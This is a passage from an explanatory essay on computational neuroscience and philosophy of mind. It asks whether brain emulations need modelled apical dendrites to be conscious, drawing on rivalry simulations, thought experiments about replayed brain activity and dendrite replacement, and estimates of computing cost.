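Thalamic spikes also raise a coupling variable that ranges from 0 to 1 and fades over about 800 milliseconds. This variable is both the probability that a backward spike reaches the dendrite and the probability that a calcium spike in the dendrite switches the cell body to bursting. The program makes this switch by changing the reset values, as in the 2026 model.

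The team first simulated the whisker experiments. A 200-millisecond pulse of current represented a touch, which counted as detected if the layer 5 cells fired more than a set number of spikes in the following second. Manipulating the simulated dendrites and thalamus shifted the detection threshold in the same directions as in mice.

Detection in the model depends on a spike count, so anything that adds spikes should make detection easier. Giving every cell in a point-neuron network a little extra current could also lower the detection threshold. Whyte and colleagues describe the ease of bursting as a way to control how easily a stimulus sets off reverberating activity in the cortex and thalamus.

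They then used the same network and parameters to simulate binocular rivalry. Two inputs, representing gratings at right angles, went to the cell bodies on opposite sides of the ring. Inhibition reached further than excitation, so the more active side silenced the other. A slow current then built up in the active cells and made them less excitable. Eventually the silenced cells escaped inhibition and fired a few single spikes, which activated the thalamus. The dendrites of these cells then began to produce calcium spikes, and the cells fired in bursts and silenced the previously active side.

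A percept counted as dominant when its cells fired at least 5 spikes per second more than their competitors for more than 250 milliseconds. With equal inputs, each percept lasted about 3 seconds on average. When the team weakened one input, the percept from the other input lasted about 6.5 seconds, while the weakened one lasted about 2. Strengthening both inputs made the percepts alternate faster, up to about 15 times a minute. People show both patterns, which are among the propositions about rivalry that Levelt put forward in 1965.

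To see what the dendrites contributed, the team added a constant current to the apical compartments or the thalamic cells, on one side of the ring or both.

| Change to the model | On one side of the ring | On both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Excite the apical dendrites | That side's percept lasts longer | Percepts alternate more slowly |
| Inhibit the apical dendrites | That side's percept is shorter | Percepts alternate faster |
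| Inhibit the thalamus | That side's percept is shorter | Percepts alternate faster |

These comparisons were all made within a network of two-compartment cells. They show that coupling affects the timing of rivalry in that network, but not that a network needs dendrites to produce rivalry. Whyte and colleagues point out that earlier spiking models of rivalry use point neurons. They also concede that a much simpler model, which tracks only the average firing rate of each population, would describe their own network's alternations well.

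*New insights into binocular rivalry from the reconstruction of evolving percepts* describes a different network model, in which three ingredients were enough to produce realistic alternation: irregular activity from a balance of excitation and inhibition, competition between two groups of cells, and slow fatigue in cells that have been firing. Removing any of them eliminated key features of rivalry. None of the three is a dendritic process. In Whyte and colleagues' model, the fatigue that ends each percept is also in the cell body.

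The two-compartment cells add predictions about experiments on dendrites. The views from a mouse's two eyes overlap too little for good binocular rivalry, but researchers can study a similar alternation by showing mice two overlapping patterns of moving stripes. If the model is right, exciting the tufts of cells that respond to one pattern should make that percept last longer. A point-neuron model that reproduces rivalry equally well has no dendrites to excite, so its builders would have to decide what the experiment corresponds to in their network.

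The rivalry model also leaves out the combination of sensory signals with feedback from the rest of the cortex, which is much of what the theories are about. It has only one level of cortex, so the tufts receive input from the thalamus and from random background activity, but no feedback from higher areas. It therefore tests only whether thalamic control of bursting can support competition between percepts.

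### Waking and sleep without dendrites

During waking, cortical neurons fire irregularly and mostly out of step. In deep sleep, large groups of them alternate between firing and silence, which produces slow waves. According to Pastorelli and colleagues, networks of single-compartment neurons can already produce both patterns. These networks rely on spike-frequency adaptation, the tendency of a neuron to become less excitable as it fires.

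In the neuron model these networks use, adaptation is a current w that opposes the input:

τ dw/dt = a(V − E) − w

V is the cell's voltage, E is its resting voltage, a sets how strongly w follows the voltage between spikes, and τ sets how slowly w changes. Each spike also increases w by an amount b. If b is small, the cells keep exciting one another and firing continues. If b is large, a period of firing builds up so much adaptation that activity collapses across the network. The cells stay quiet while w fades, then a little input starts them firing again, and this repeating cycle is a slow wave.

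So a point-neuron emulation could have waking-like activity by day and slow waves by night even though its tufts never had any special effect. In a real brain, adaptation and apical coupling probably change together, because acetylcholine and noradrenaline affect both. Someone who saw the right brain waves in an emulation might therefore assume that coupling had changed too, when only the adaptation parameter b had changed.

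Point neurons can reproduce features of sleep besides its waves. Pastorelli and colleagues cite single-compartment networks that imitated apical amplification while learning "awake" and apical isolation while "asleep". After sleeping, the networks performed better and used less energy. They object, however, that such networks cannot make full use of apical mechanisms, such as the jump to much higher firing rates when the two kinds of input coincide.

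### One circuit built twice

The most direct way to see what dendrites contribute to a network is to build the same circuit with and without them. Rössert, Pozzorini and colleagues (2016) did this in *Automated point-neuron simplification of data-driven microcircuit models*. They took a detailed reconstruction of a small piece of rat touch cortex and turned every cell into a point neuron.

They moved each synapse to the cell body and passed its current through a filter that imitated the dendrite's smoothing effect, with separate filters for excitatory and inhibitory input. They then fitted each point neuron to the behaviour of its detailed counterpart. In a range of simulated experiments, the simplified network agreed well with the original, although its activity died out slightly more readily.

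The agreement holds around an "operating point", a chosen level of network activity at which the team calculated the filters and fitted the neurons. If the brain state changes, the best filters and neuron settings may change too. A fixed filter also cannot let a spike at the cell body make the tuft more responsive a few milliseconds later. The original circuit was unlikely to reveal this limit, because it was a piece of cortex without the other areas that would send feedback to its tufts.

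Billeh, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Integration of Structural and Functional Data into Multi-scale Models of Mouse Primary Visual Cortex*, built two versions of a model of about 230,000 neurons, one using neurons with reconstructed branches and the other using point neurons. The connections between cells were identical in both. The team adjusted synapse strengths until the models reproduced recordings from mice watching visual stimuli. For the questions they investigated, the two versions had similar distributions of firing rates.

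The agreement between the two versions is good evidence that branches alone make little difference to how much the cells of the visual cortex fire. But the branches in the detailed version were passive, with the channels that produce spikes only at the cell body. Neither version could therefore produce a dendritic calcium spike, which the theories depend on and which one of Hay and colleagues' neurons also lacks. We can therefore learn almost nothing about apical amplification from the agreement.

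### How equal averages can hide different responses

Suppose sensory input and feedback are each present half the time, independently, so that a cell spends a quarter of its time in each of the four combinations. This table compares the firing rates, in spikes per second, of two hypothetical cells, one that amplifies and one that simply adds.

| Input | Amplifying cell | Adding cell |
|---|---|---|
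| None | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback alone | 0 | 10 |
| Sensory input alone | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 10 | 10 |

Both cells have the same average firing rate, but feedback makes the adding cell fire when there is no visual stimulus, while it triples the amplifying cell's response to a stimulus that is present. A modeller who adjusted synapses until the average rates matched would have no reason to notice this difference.

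Recording responses to pictures is a better check but has the same weakness if nobody controls the feedback. The response to sensory input, averaged over moments with and without feedback, is 20 for the amplifying cell and 15 for the adding cell. Slightly stronger sensory synapses on the adding cell could close that gap but still leave the effect of feedback wrong.

To find out whether two versions of a network treat feedback alike, someone has to stimulate the apical inputs in both and compare the output. The experiment of Suzuki and Larkum, who lit up the tufts of mice, offers a model for this. It could run as follows:

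1. Build the two versions with the same wiring, one from point neurons and one from two-compartment neurons that can produce calcium spikes. Tune each to match ordinary recordings of waking activity, and then fix its parameters.
2. Activate the same set of synapses on layer 5 tufts in both versions, at several strengths, with sensory input absent, weak or strong. Vary the delay between the two by a few milliseconds.
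3. Repeat the runs with extra input near the cell body in place of the tuft input, at a strength that has the same effect when sensory input is weak.
4. Simulate an anaesthetic in both versions and repeat everything.
5. Compare the number and timing of spikes in the stimulated cells, and the activity that follows in the thalamus and in other areas of cortex.

The third step tests whether one input can replace the other at a fixed ratio, as it can in a point neuron. In a network of coupled cells, a ratio that holds when sensory input is weak should fail when it is strong.

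Simulating the anaesthetic in the two-compartment version by setting the coupling to zero would assume the result. A fairer test would be to reduce thalamic input and metabotropic receptor activity and see whether decoupling follows. In the point-neuron version, increasing adaptation could simulate the anaesthetic, since it produces slow waves. But adaptation makes a cell less responsive to all its inputs, whereas in anaesthetised mice mainly tuft input loses its effect.

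If the builders instead weakened only the tuft synapses during anaesthesia, the point-neuron version would probably pass this part of the test. It would still have to match the waking responses, in which the effect of feedback depends on the cell's other inputs, so the comparison has to include both states.

Ideally, researchers would make the same measurements in living mice. If the two versions disagree, the one with dendrites may still be wrong, since its channel densities and coupling rule are guesses. The stimulated cells might differ between versions while the rest of the network does not, if losing a few spikes from each burst has no effect on the cells that receive them. Alternatively, the thalamus might spread the difference across the cortex. If the point-neuron version matched at every stage, the missing dendrites would make no difference to the network's processing, but this would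 not show whether the same activity is enough for experience.

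## Do the theories need the dendrite itself, or only what it does?

Whether the same activity is enough for experience depends on why coupling matters. On the network-function view, experience needs only the right activity and interactions between neurons, and coupling matters because it helps produce them. On the cell-function view, experience also needs the right integration inside each neuron, which a model may carry out. On the physical-mechanism view, experience needs the physical process itself, so computing a description of it is not enough.

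### The case for each view

The network-function view starts from the fact that a neuron affects the rest of the brain almost entirely through its spikes. If a simplified neuron responds to the same inputs with the same spikes as the original, the cells that receive them will behave the same and contribute the same things to memory, speech and action. It is hard to see how a difference inside the cell could change a person's experience if it affects nothing else in the brain.

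Much of the evidence for the dendritic theories fits this view. Suzuki and Larkum, for example, measured decoupling as a loss of output, so their experiment cannot show that anything besides output matters. Marvan and colleagues seem to hold a version of it, since they think the dendrite is necessary for the network dynamics that make up experience.

Defenders of the cell-function view can question whether a cell's outer membrane should decide which interactions count. The tuft and the cell body of a layer 5 neuron can each help set off a spike in the other. If interactions between neighbouring neurons matter to experience, it seems arbitrary to ignore this one because it happens within one cell.

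Anaesthesia gives this view some support. In *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience*, Aru, Larkum and Shine (2023) point out that the brain's structure does not change under anaesthesia, and that local responses in primary sensory areas can stay the same. Consciousness must therefore end because some process changes, and the loss of integration inside layer 5 cells is a candidate.

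But the same reasoning could apply at smaller scales, to single branches, ion channels and molecules. A defender of the cell-function view needs a reason to stop at two compartments. One reason comes from dendritic integration theory, according to which the coupling between the two ends of the cell is what changes when consciousness comes and goes.

Supporters of the physical-mechanism view point to cases in which a simulation plainly lacks what it simulates. Aru, Larkum and Shine use the example of cellular respiration, the reactions by which a cell gets usable energy from food. A program can predict how much energy a cell will get, but it will not keep a cell alive. If experience is like respiration, an emulation could predict everything a person would say and do without having any experience.

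The physical workings of a digital computer strengthen this case. In a simulated two-compartment neuron, the voltages of the tuft and the cell body are numbers in memory, which a processor fetches, updates and stores. The coupling conductance is also a number, and no current flows between the two compartments. The computer's parts do interact, but the pattern of their interactions depends on the chip's design and does not resemble the pattern in the brain.

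However, some processes survive simulation. A simulated calculator really adds, and we don't know whether experience is more like addition or respiration. *How in the world are we ever supposed to know if machines can be conscious?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that Aru, Larkum and Shine give no reason to think the low-level details of living cells matter to consciousness. It adds that Anil Seth, who wrote *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, has called his own similar suspicion "only an intuition".

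### Verdicts on four emulations

Four hypothetical emulations of the same brain all run on ordinary digital computers and include a simulated thalamus. The first uses point neurons whose weights come from a map of the wiring, with no adjustment for what the dendrites do. The second uses point neurons tuned to match the brain's recorded activity. The third uses two-compartment neurons, and the fourth uses detailed multicompartment models. The table shows whether each emulation would have experience under each view, assuming that coupling is essential to consciousness in mammals.

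| Emulation | Network-function view | Cell-function view | Physical-mechanism view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned point neurons | Probably not, or only in a disordered form | No | No |
| Tuned point neurons | Yes, if the interactions match as well as the activity | No | No |
| Two-compartment neurons | Yes, if the network behaves correctly | Yes, if coupling works as it does in the brain | No |
| Detailed neurons | Yes, if the network behaves correctly | Yes, if coupling works as it does in the brain | No |

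If the weights aren't tuned, feedback can be too weak, as in deep sleep, or strong enough to drive the cells, as is proposed for dreaming. Under the network-function view, feedback that strong might allow some kind of dreamlike experience.

Whether tuned point neurons could support experience under these theories depends on which properties of real neurons they match. Matching average firing rates is not enough, because feedback may still have the wrong effect. A point neuron with fixed weights cannot fully match a cell in which feedback amplifies the response to other input, but the match may not have to be perfect. Real neurons are noisy, and a person's experience presumably survives small changes in when they fire, though nobody knows how large a change it could survive.

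On the cell-function view, a more detailed neuron model does not guarantee experience. The detailed version of Billeh and colleagues' visual cortex model has branches but no dendritic calcium spikes, so its cells would fail as point neurons would. A two-compartment neuron would also fail if the coupling between its compartments stayed at zero while the emulated person was supposed to be awake.

On the physical-mechanism view, the answer is the same for every row because the rows differ only in which equations the computer solves. The answer might change for a different kind of machine, such as one with circuits in which current really flows between two parts of each artificial neuron.

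In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) sort objections to digital consciousness by whether they concern a system's inputs and outputs, its algorithm, or its physical structure. They note that a critic who thinks consciousness depends on more than spikes could be objecting at any of these levels. The critic might also not be objecting to digital consciousness at all, but only narrowing down which algorithms could produce it.

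The cell-function view is of this last kind. A two-compartment neuron follows a different algorithm from a point neuron, and an ordinary computer can run either. Campero and colleagues also point out that someone could think consciousness is a matter of computation and still deny that digital computers can be conscious, if the computation has to be analog, meaning that it works with continuous physical quantities. So a person can hold the physical-mechanism view and still think that brains compute.

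### What the theorists have written

In June 2023, Jaan Aru, Matthew Larkum and James Shine released a preprint on whether large language models could be conscious. They argued that these models lack the architecture of the cortex and thalamus, the sensory input of an animal, and "skin in the game", meaning that a living system's existence depends on what it does. In the abstract, reproduced in the blog post *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of biology* (2023), they wrote that future AI systems could overcome the first two problems.

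The LessWrong essay quotes a more specific passage from the preprint, where the authors allow that future systems might have "perhaps something equivalent to computations happening on the dendrites". This is close to the cell-function view, since an equivalent computation would remove their objection about dendrites. Their more lasting doubt was about life and survival.

Aru, Larkum and Shine are more cautious in the later version. They cut two sentences, one about overcoming the first two problems and one about an equivalent of dendritic computation. They now say that consciousness "might be implementable in principle" but could need a level of computational detail beyond present and perhaps future AI systems.

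Their clearest statement about point neurons, also in the later version, is that "more than simple connections between integrate-and-fire neurons" is responsible for consciousness in mammals. They add in the same sentence that they are not arguing that the mammalian brain is the only architecture that could support consciousness. Their claim is therefore about how mammals come to be conscious, and it does not by itself rule out experience in a point-neuron emulation.

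They come closer to that question when they observe that AI algorithms leave out the processes within neurons. They write that this is reasonable if consciousness occurs at the level of interactions between neurons, but "we do not know whether that assumption is correct". So they leave the network-function view open, and they leave the physical-mechanism view open too by suggesting that consciousness, like respiration, may be inseparable from its underlying machinery. They also state that they are not claiming software could never capture consciousness.

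Aru has since moved further towards the physical-mechanism view with Borjan Milinkovic. They summarise their position, which they call biological computationalism, in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026). They say that computation in the brain has three special properties:

- It is *hybrid*, because discrete events such as spikes and continuous changes such as shifting voltages constantly affect one another.
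- It is *scale-inseparable*, because no clean line divides the algorithm from the physical parts that carry it out. A change in the parts changes the computation.
- It is *metabolically grounded*, because the need to save energy shapes what the brain computes and how.

They conclude that in the brain "the algorithm is the substrate". They list dendritic integration among the brain's basic computational operations, alongside ion flows and electromagnetic interactions. They contrast these physical processes with digital systems, which in their view mostly simulate functions.

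On this view, adding simulated compartments to a digital emulation would not help. A second compartment gives the program another equation to solve, but the program is still separate from the hardware and could run on a different computer. In the talk *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, Milinkovic says that digital systems only approximate continuous change, whereas biological systems have it, and that in biology "computational time is physical time". An operator could pause an emulation between two time steps for a week without changing its results, but nobody could pause the current flowing down a dendrite in this way.

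Milinkovic and Aru say that if consciousness depends on computation of this kind, it may need a machine organised in the same way. The machine could be made of other materials, so they do not claim that only living things can be conscious. Milinkovic calls it a completely open question whether anyone can build such a machine. Speaking for himself, Aru goes a little further. According to The Transmitter's *Modern AI is simply no match for the complexity likely required*, a summary of a podcast interview with him, consciousness requires biological details that include signal integration in dendrites and loops between the cortex and thalamus.

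These later views are Milinkovic and Aru's and are not part of dendritic integration theory. Suzuki, Larkum and Bachmann can hold that theory without accepting that the brain's algorithm and substrate are inseparable, and Phillips and Marvan can do the same with apical amplification. However, Larkum has joined Aru and Albert Gidon in questioning whether either neural activity or computation can explain consciousness.

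### Playing a brain's activity back

In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) adapt a story by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff into a thought experiment that separates a brain's firing from the interactions that normally produce it. A participant presses a button when she sees a green light, while equipment records every spike in every neuron of her brain. Gidon and colleagues start from the hypothesis that this firing causes her experience, then change the brain in three steps.

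1. They play the recording back into the same neurons. An electrode at each cell body forces its voltage to follow the recording and overrides every other influence. The neurons that control her finger also fire as before, so she presses the button.
2. They play it back again while light blocks every synapse in her brain. The neurons can no longer affect one another, but the electrodes make them fire exactly as they did before. The connections to the motor neurons in her spinal cord still work, so she presses the button again.
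3. They cut out her visual cortex, keep it alive, and play the recording into both parts of the brain. They do this first with the tissue still in place and then with it removed.

At each step, readers have to decide whether she still experiences green. Those who say yes to all three have no obvious reason to object to further cuts, and will end up attributing an experience to neurons scattered far apart. Those who say no at any step have to say what experience needs besides firing.

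Gidon and colleagues apply several theories to the experiment. According to integrated information theory, she loses consciousness at the first step, because the electrodes stop her neurons from affecting one another. Under theories that identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field, she could lose it at the third, because moving the tissue changes the field. Gidon and colleagues think recurrent processing theory gives no reason to believe she loses it at any step. If the role of feedback is to make certain neurons fire, a recording can do that too.

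Two of the four founders of dendritic integration theory write that it is "agnostic about the intrinsic necessity of apical causality". The theory, at least as it stood in 2022, does not say whether the apical dendrite's influence matters in itself or only because of the spikes it leads to, so it does not choose between the first two views.

The three views differ on the replay. The network-function view holds that experience requires interactions as well as activity, so its defenders can say that the participant loses her experience at the first step. Defenders of the cell-function view can agree, because the dendrites no longer affect when the cells fire.

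A defender of the physical-mechanism view could also appeal to calcium spikes in the dendrites. At the first step, the synapses still work and the electrodes are at the cell bodies, so the tufts should receive their usual input and the usual backward spikes. The dendrites should then produce calcium spikes much as they did before, even though the current they send down can no longer change the cell's output. If the calcium spikes themselves are what matters, she may still experience green. At the second step, the tufts receive no input, so most of the calcium spikes should disappear. Gidon and colleagues treat experience at the first step but not the second as evidence that biochemical processes at the synapse are important, but the loss of calcium spikes would explain the same result.

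The most direct reply to the thought experiment is that experience depends on more than firing. A recording of one side of a chess game contains all of that player's moves, but it doesn't play chess, because it would make the same moves whatever the opponent did. Similarly, a replay reproduces the results of the brain's processing without doing any of it.

Gidon and colleagues ask what justifies this reply, apart from a wish to avoid concluding that scattered brains are conscious. A heart would still pump blood if someone replayed the recorded activity of its muscle cells, even if the cells no longer influenced one another, and they ask why the brain should be different. One answer is that pumping consists in moving blood, so anything that reproduces the movement is enough. The comparison with the heart can't settle whether experience consists in firing or in the processing that leads to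 firing, which is the point in dispute. Gidon and colleagues accept that cause and effect between cells may be essential only in the brain.

Unlike a replay, an emulation has simulated neurons that respond to one another and to new input. But tuning can make an emulation more like a replay. If builders adjusted a point-neuron network until it reproduced one long recording, they would know that it could repeat that activity, but much less about what it would do in a new situation. On the network-function view, they would therefore have reason to test the network with inputs they did not use for tuning.

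### A device that does nothing

The chess reply relies on counterfactuals, facts about what a system would have done if its input had been different. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) argue in *Does neural computation feel like something?* that relying on counterfactuals leads to a paradox. They are arguing against computational functionalism, the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever carries it out.

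Gidon and colleagues simulated a small visual system with two input nodes and a ring of five cortical neurons. Each neuron has a single compartment, so it counts as a point neuron, although it produces spikes with realistic sodium and potassium currents. A green light activates both input nodes and makes all five neurons fire. A red or blue light activates only one node, which makes only one neuron fire. The researchers use the network's response to green as a stand-in for whatever computation a functionalist thinks is conscious, but they do not claim that this network is conscious.

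They recorded the voltage of each neuron during the green light and then attached a simulated device to each neuron. The device measures the neuron's voltage V, compares it with the recorded voltage Vr, and injects a current in proportion to the difference:

I = k(Vr − V)

The constant k is large enough for the device to correct any difference almost at once. If the light is red, the device supplies the current that the missing input node would have provided, and all five neurons fire as they did for green. If the light is green, V already equals Vr, so the device injects nothing and the neurons make one another fire in the normal way.

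But with the device switched on, the network can no longer respond to any other colour. If a computation includes what the system would have done with other inputs, switching on the device changes it. A functionalist who thinks this computation is conscious must then say that the experience changes or disappears, even though every neuron behaves exactly as it would have without the device. Gidon and colleagues call the device a "counterfactual eraser" and conclude that its effect casts doubt on the idea that consciousness arises from computation.

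A functionalist could reply that the device hides the network's abilities without removing them. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it won't break if dropped. Likewise, the five neurons would still respond differently to red if the device were off. Gidon and colleagues anticipate a similar reply and argue that the device is part of the system, because the system can't reach its other states while the device is on. The dispute is then about where the relevant system ends, a question functionalists do need to answer.

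One could also reply that experience depends only on the causes and effects that actually occur. A device would then make a difference if it injected current, but not if it stayed idle. This reply creates a difficulty for functionalists, who usually rely on counterfactuals to say which computation a physical object performs. As Gidon and colleagues recall, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that without counterfactuals, any object that changes state, even a rock, could count as performing a computation.

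Gidon and colleagues acknowledge that the paradox also arises for integrated information theory, which, like functionalism, depends on what a system could do. They do not regard this as a formal challenge to that theory, because the theory is about what a system is, and the device changes what the system is.

If the argument succeeds, it counts against two-compartment and detailed emulations as much as point-neuron ones, because a device could hold every compartment to its recorded voltage. It therefore gives no reason to prefer an emulation with dendrites. Gidon and colleagues suggest that consciousness may depend instead on counterfactuals that follow from the brain's physical make-up, which no one can erase without changing the brain itself. That suggestion, which Larkum co-authored, is close to the physical-mechanism view.

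### Replacing dendrites one at a time

In a much older thought experiment, from 1980, Zenon Pylyshyn imagined someone gradually replacing a person's neurons with microchips that did the same job. This would remove the biological material but keep the interactions. David Chalmers later used this kind of replacement to argue that experience would survive it.

The gradual replacement thought experiment can be applied to dendrites alone. Suppose a surgeon removes the apical dendrite of one layer 5 neuron and attaches a tiny electronic gate to the stump. The gate receives signals from all the axons that used to end on the dendrite. It detects backward spikes from the cell body, responds to inhibition and neuromodulators, and sends current into the cell whenever the dendrite would have. The neuron fires exactly as before, and no other neuron is affected. The surgeon repeats this cell by cell until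 the brain has no apical dendrites left.

The person behaves normally throughout and says that green still looks green. If her experience is gone, it either vanished suddenly or faded. A sudden loss would mean that replacing one dendrite among a vast number ended all her experience. If it faded, there was a time when she had only a faint experience of green but sincerely described it as vivid, while her reasoning and memory worked perfectly. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that her experience would stay the same.

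He also imagines a switch between the original circuit and its replacement. If the two produced different experiences, flipping the switch back and forth would change the person's experience each time. Yet she would never notice, because noticing would require her neurons to fire differently.

If the argument works, mammals do not need the apical dendrite itself to be conscious, and the physical-mechanism view is wrong about this part of the cell. But the argument does not decide between the other two views, because the gate preserves both the integration and the firing. It also does not support using a point neuron with fixed weights. If the surgeon installed one, the cell would fire differently whenever the effect of feedback should have depended on the cell's other input, and the argument's main premise would be false.

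The surgeon example does help clarify the cell-function view. The surgeon could place the gate outside the cell, or build it from a second point unit connected in both directions, since two such units can perform the same function as two compartments. A defender of the view might object that the integration no longer happens inside a single cell, but it is unclear why location should matter. A more plausible version of the view requires only that the two streams combine in the right way, whether or not they do so inside one cell.

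Defenders of the physical-mechanism view can reply that identical firing does not show that the experience is the same. The person's motor neurons produce her reports, and the thought experiment holds their firing fixed. Her report that green still looked vivid is therefore not evidence for either side, because she would say so whether or not it did, just as the participant in the replay presses the button whatever she experiences.

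Chalmers's argument now depends on the claim that nobody could be so wrong about their own experience while thinking clearly. Some people who lose their sight through brain damage insist that they can see, so such errors are possible. But these people also have problems with memory, reasoning or monitoring their own perception, and the person with the gates has none. Chalmers's claim is plausible but unproven.

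Integrated information theory gives a definite reason to reject the view that reproducing what the dendrite does is enough. Under this theory, two systems with the same firing but different physical causes and effects can have different experiences, or one may have none. Aru, Larkum and Shine write that, under the theory, software cannot be conscious because it lacks real cause-effect power.

Milinkovic and Aru's position suggests instead that no such gate could exist. If the brain's computation is inseparable from its parts, a device made from different parts would compute something else, and sooner or later the cell would fire differently. This is partly an empirical claim. Spieler and colleagues' small network predicted the spikes of a simulated layer 5 neuron very accurately, which is some evidence against the claim, but the simulation may leave out the features that Milinkovic and Aru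 consider essential.

A person could also accept that a brain with the gates has experience and still deny that an emulation does. Each gate receives real transmitter and delivers real current to a living cell. In an emulation, a program replaces the gates, the cells and everything between them, and nothing passes physically from one neuron to the next. To cover emulations, the argument needs a further step, in which a computer takes over the interactions between the parts as well as the work of each part. Defenders of the physical-mechanism view have most reason to resist this step.

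### Birds and octopuses

Birds have no six-layered cortex, so they lack the layer 5 pyramidal neurons of mammals. Octopuses have neither a cortex nor a thalamus, and their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. If either animal is conscious, consciousness in general does not require the anatomy that the dendritic theories describe.

The evidence that birds are conscious is indirect. The LessWrong essay mentions a study of carrion crows in which activity in one part of the forebrain correlated with whether the birds perceived a stimulus. The activity resembled patterns that researchers associate with a global workspace in primates. But a crow's response, like a mouse's lick, doesn't show whether the animal had an experience.

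The theories are compatible with birds being conscious. In 2019, Aru and his colleagues predicted that *cortical* processing without layer 5 pyramidal neurons would be unconscious, which doesn't cover birds because they have no such cortex. In 2023, Aru, Larkum and Shine cited research on consciousness in other animals and noted that some of the large-scale features researchers link to consciousness extend even to invertebrates.

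Conscious birds would still be a problem for the cell-function view, because its defenders would have to find the same kind of integration elsewhere. A bird's neurons might combine feedforward and feedback signals on dendrites of another shape, or the integration might be spread across several neurons, as it can be across two connected units in a model. If neither is true, the natural conclusion would be that integration inside the cell is one way to produce the right network activity and that birds produce it another way, which would favour the network-function view.

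Anaesthesia offers a way to investigate this. Vets use isoflurane on birds, one of the drugs that decoupled layer 5 neurons in mice. It must make birds unresponsive without acting on layer 5 cells. Researchers could look for neurons in a bird's forebrain that respond much more strongly when feedforward and feedback signals coincide, then test whether isoflurane abolishes that response. If it did, birds would probably have a functional equivalent of coupling. If birds had nothing like coupling, decoupling might be less important to anaesthesia in mammals, since the same drug would make birds unresponsive without it.

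None of this shows that a computer could be conscious. Crows and octopuses have different brains from ours, but they too have living neurons with ion channels, chemical transmitters and a constant need for energy. If crows and octopuses are conscious, that would refute the version of the physical-mechanism view that requires an apical dendrite, but experience could still require living cells, or the kind of hybrid physical computation that Milinkovic and Aru describe.

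## How much more computation would dendrites require?

On the cell-function view, an emulation has to carry out the integration inside each pyramidal neuron. Leaving out the apical dendrites to save computing power would then remove the experience from the emulation. How much computing power this would save depends on how many cells need a dendrite, how many compartments each dendrite needs, and how a large simulation's computing time is divided among its tasks.

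### Counting the operations

A program that simulates spiking neurons does two kinds of work. At every time step, it updates the voltage and other variables of each compartment. Whenever a neuron fires, it also changes the input to every neuron that receives the spike. If all the neurons have the same number of compartments, one second of brain activity takes

N × K × u × s + S × r × e

floating-point operations, meaning additions, multiplications and other single steps of arithmetic. In the first term, N is the number of neurons, K is the number of compartments in each, u is the number of operations needed to update one compartment, and s is the number of time steps per second. In the second, S is the number of synapses, r is the average firing rate, and e is the number of operations per synaptic event, which is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. To keep up with real time, a computer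 has to do all this every second, so the formula also gives the speed it needs in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s.

The neuron equations give a rough value for u. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs about five operations per step: subtract the resting voltage, multiply by the leak, add the input current, multiply by the step length, and add the result to the old voltage. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) used neurons like this with four types of synapse, each with a conductance that jumps when a spike arrives and then decays. Each type adds about four operations, for a total of about 20.

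An apical compartment takes more operations. The equations Pastorelli and colleagues use for theirs require about 50 additions, multiplications and divisions, plus three exponentials or powers. A processor computes each of those three as a series of simpler operations, so 100 operations is a reasonable round figure for the whole compartment.

Simulating a synaptic event takes very little arithmetic, perhaps one multiplication and one addition to add the synapse's weight to the target's total input. Simulating synapses that learn takes more.

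### Why a dendrite may add little time

Each synaptic event takes little computation, but there are a great many of them. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cortex beneath a square millimetre of brain surface can produce a billion per second. A neuron with 10,000 synapses, whose inputs each fire seven times per second, receives 70,000 events per second, which take about 140,000 operations. Updating the same neuron as a point once per millisecond takes only 20,000 operations per second. Updating it every tenth of a millisecond takes 200,000, slightly more than the synaptic events.

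By this count, a dendrite would add a lot of computation, with 100,000 more operations per second at the longer time step and a million more at the shorter one. But a test by Pastorelli and colleagues suggests that operation counts are a poor predictor of how long a simulation takes.

They simulated a network of 12,500 cells with 1,250 input synapses each, first with point neurons and then with their two-compartment neuron. Both networks fired at about 1.23 spikes per second. Computing time divided by firing rate was 57.42 seconds per hertz for the point neurons and 59.60 for the two-compartment neurons, a difference of about 4%, which is less than twice the combined uncertainty of the two measurements. Each neuron received only about 1,500 synaptic events per second, so with 20 operations per step for a point neuron and 100 for an apical compartment, the second compartment should have multiplied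 the arithmetic by five or six. Their point neuron is more elaborate than the one counted above, but even if it took 50 operations per step, the arithmetic should have roughly tripled. Since computing time rose so little, arithmetic can't have taken up much of it.

Pastorelli and colleagues explain that exchanging spikes and simulating synaptic activity usually take most of the running time of a network simulation. An event may need only two operations, but the program also has to look up the synapse and the neuron that receives the spike, which are often in distant parts of memory. In the time it spends waiting for them, the processor could do a hundred operations or more. The program can store a second compartment's variables next to those of the first, so it has little extra to look up.

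The 4% figure comes from a small network on a single server with 32 parallel threads. The software may also have solved the two neuron models by different numerical methods, which could make the figure understate the extra computation. The result is good evidence that a second compartment can add very little computation, but the 4% figure may not hold for a brain-sized network on thousands of processors.

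### Four emulations of a human brain

The same formula can compare four emulations: one with point neurons throughout, one with two compartments for thick-tufted layer 5 cells only, one with two compartments for every pyramidal neuron in the cortex, and one with hundreds of compartments for every neuron in the brain. The first three use these assumptions.

| Quantity | Main value | Range | Basis |
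|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion, of which 16.3 billion in the cortex | None | Lu and colleagues |
| Synapses | 180 trillion | 48–350 trillion | Lu and colleagues; Golosio and colleagues for the top of the range |
| Firing rate per second | 7 | 1–10 | Lu and colleagues; Pastorelli and colleagues for the bottom and Golosio and colleagues for the top |
| Time steps per second | 10,000 | 1,000–10,000 | Golosio and colleagues, who put spike timing below a millisecond; Lu and colleagues for the bottom |
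| Operations per step, point neuron | 20 | 5–50 | Count of the equations |
| Operations per step, apical compartment | 100 | 50–200 | Count of the equations |
| Operations per synaptic event | 2 | 1–10 | One multiplication and one addition; more for learning |

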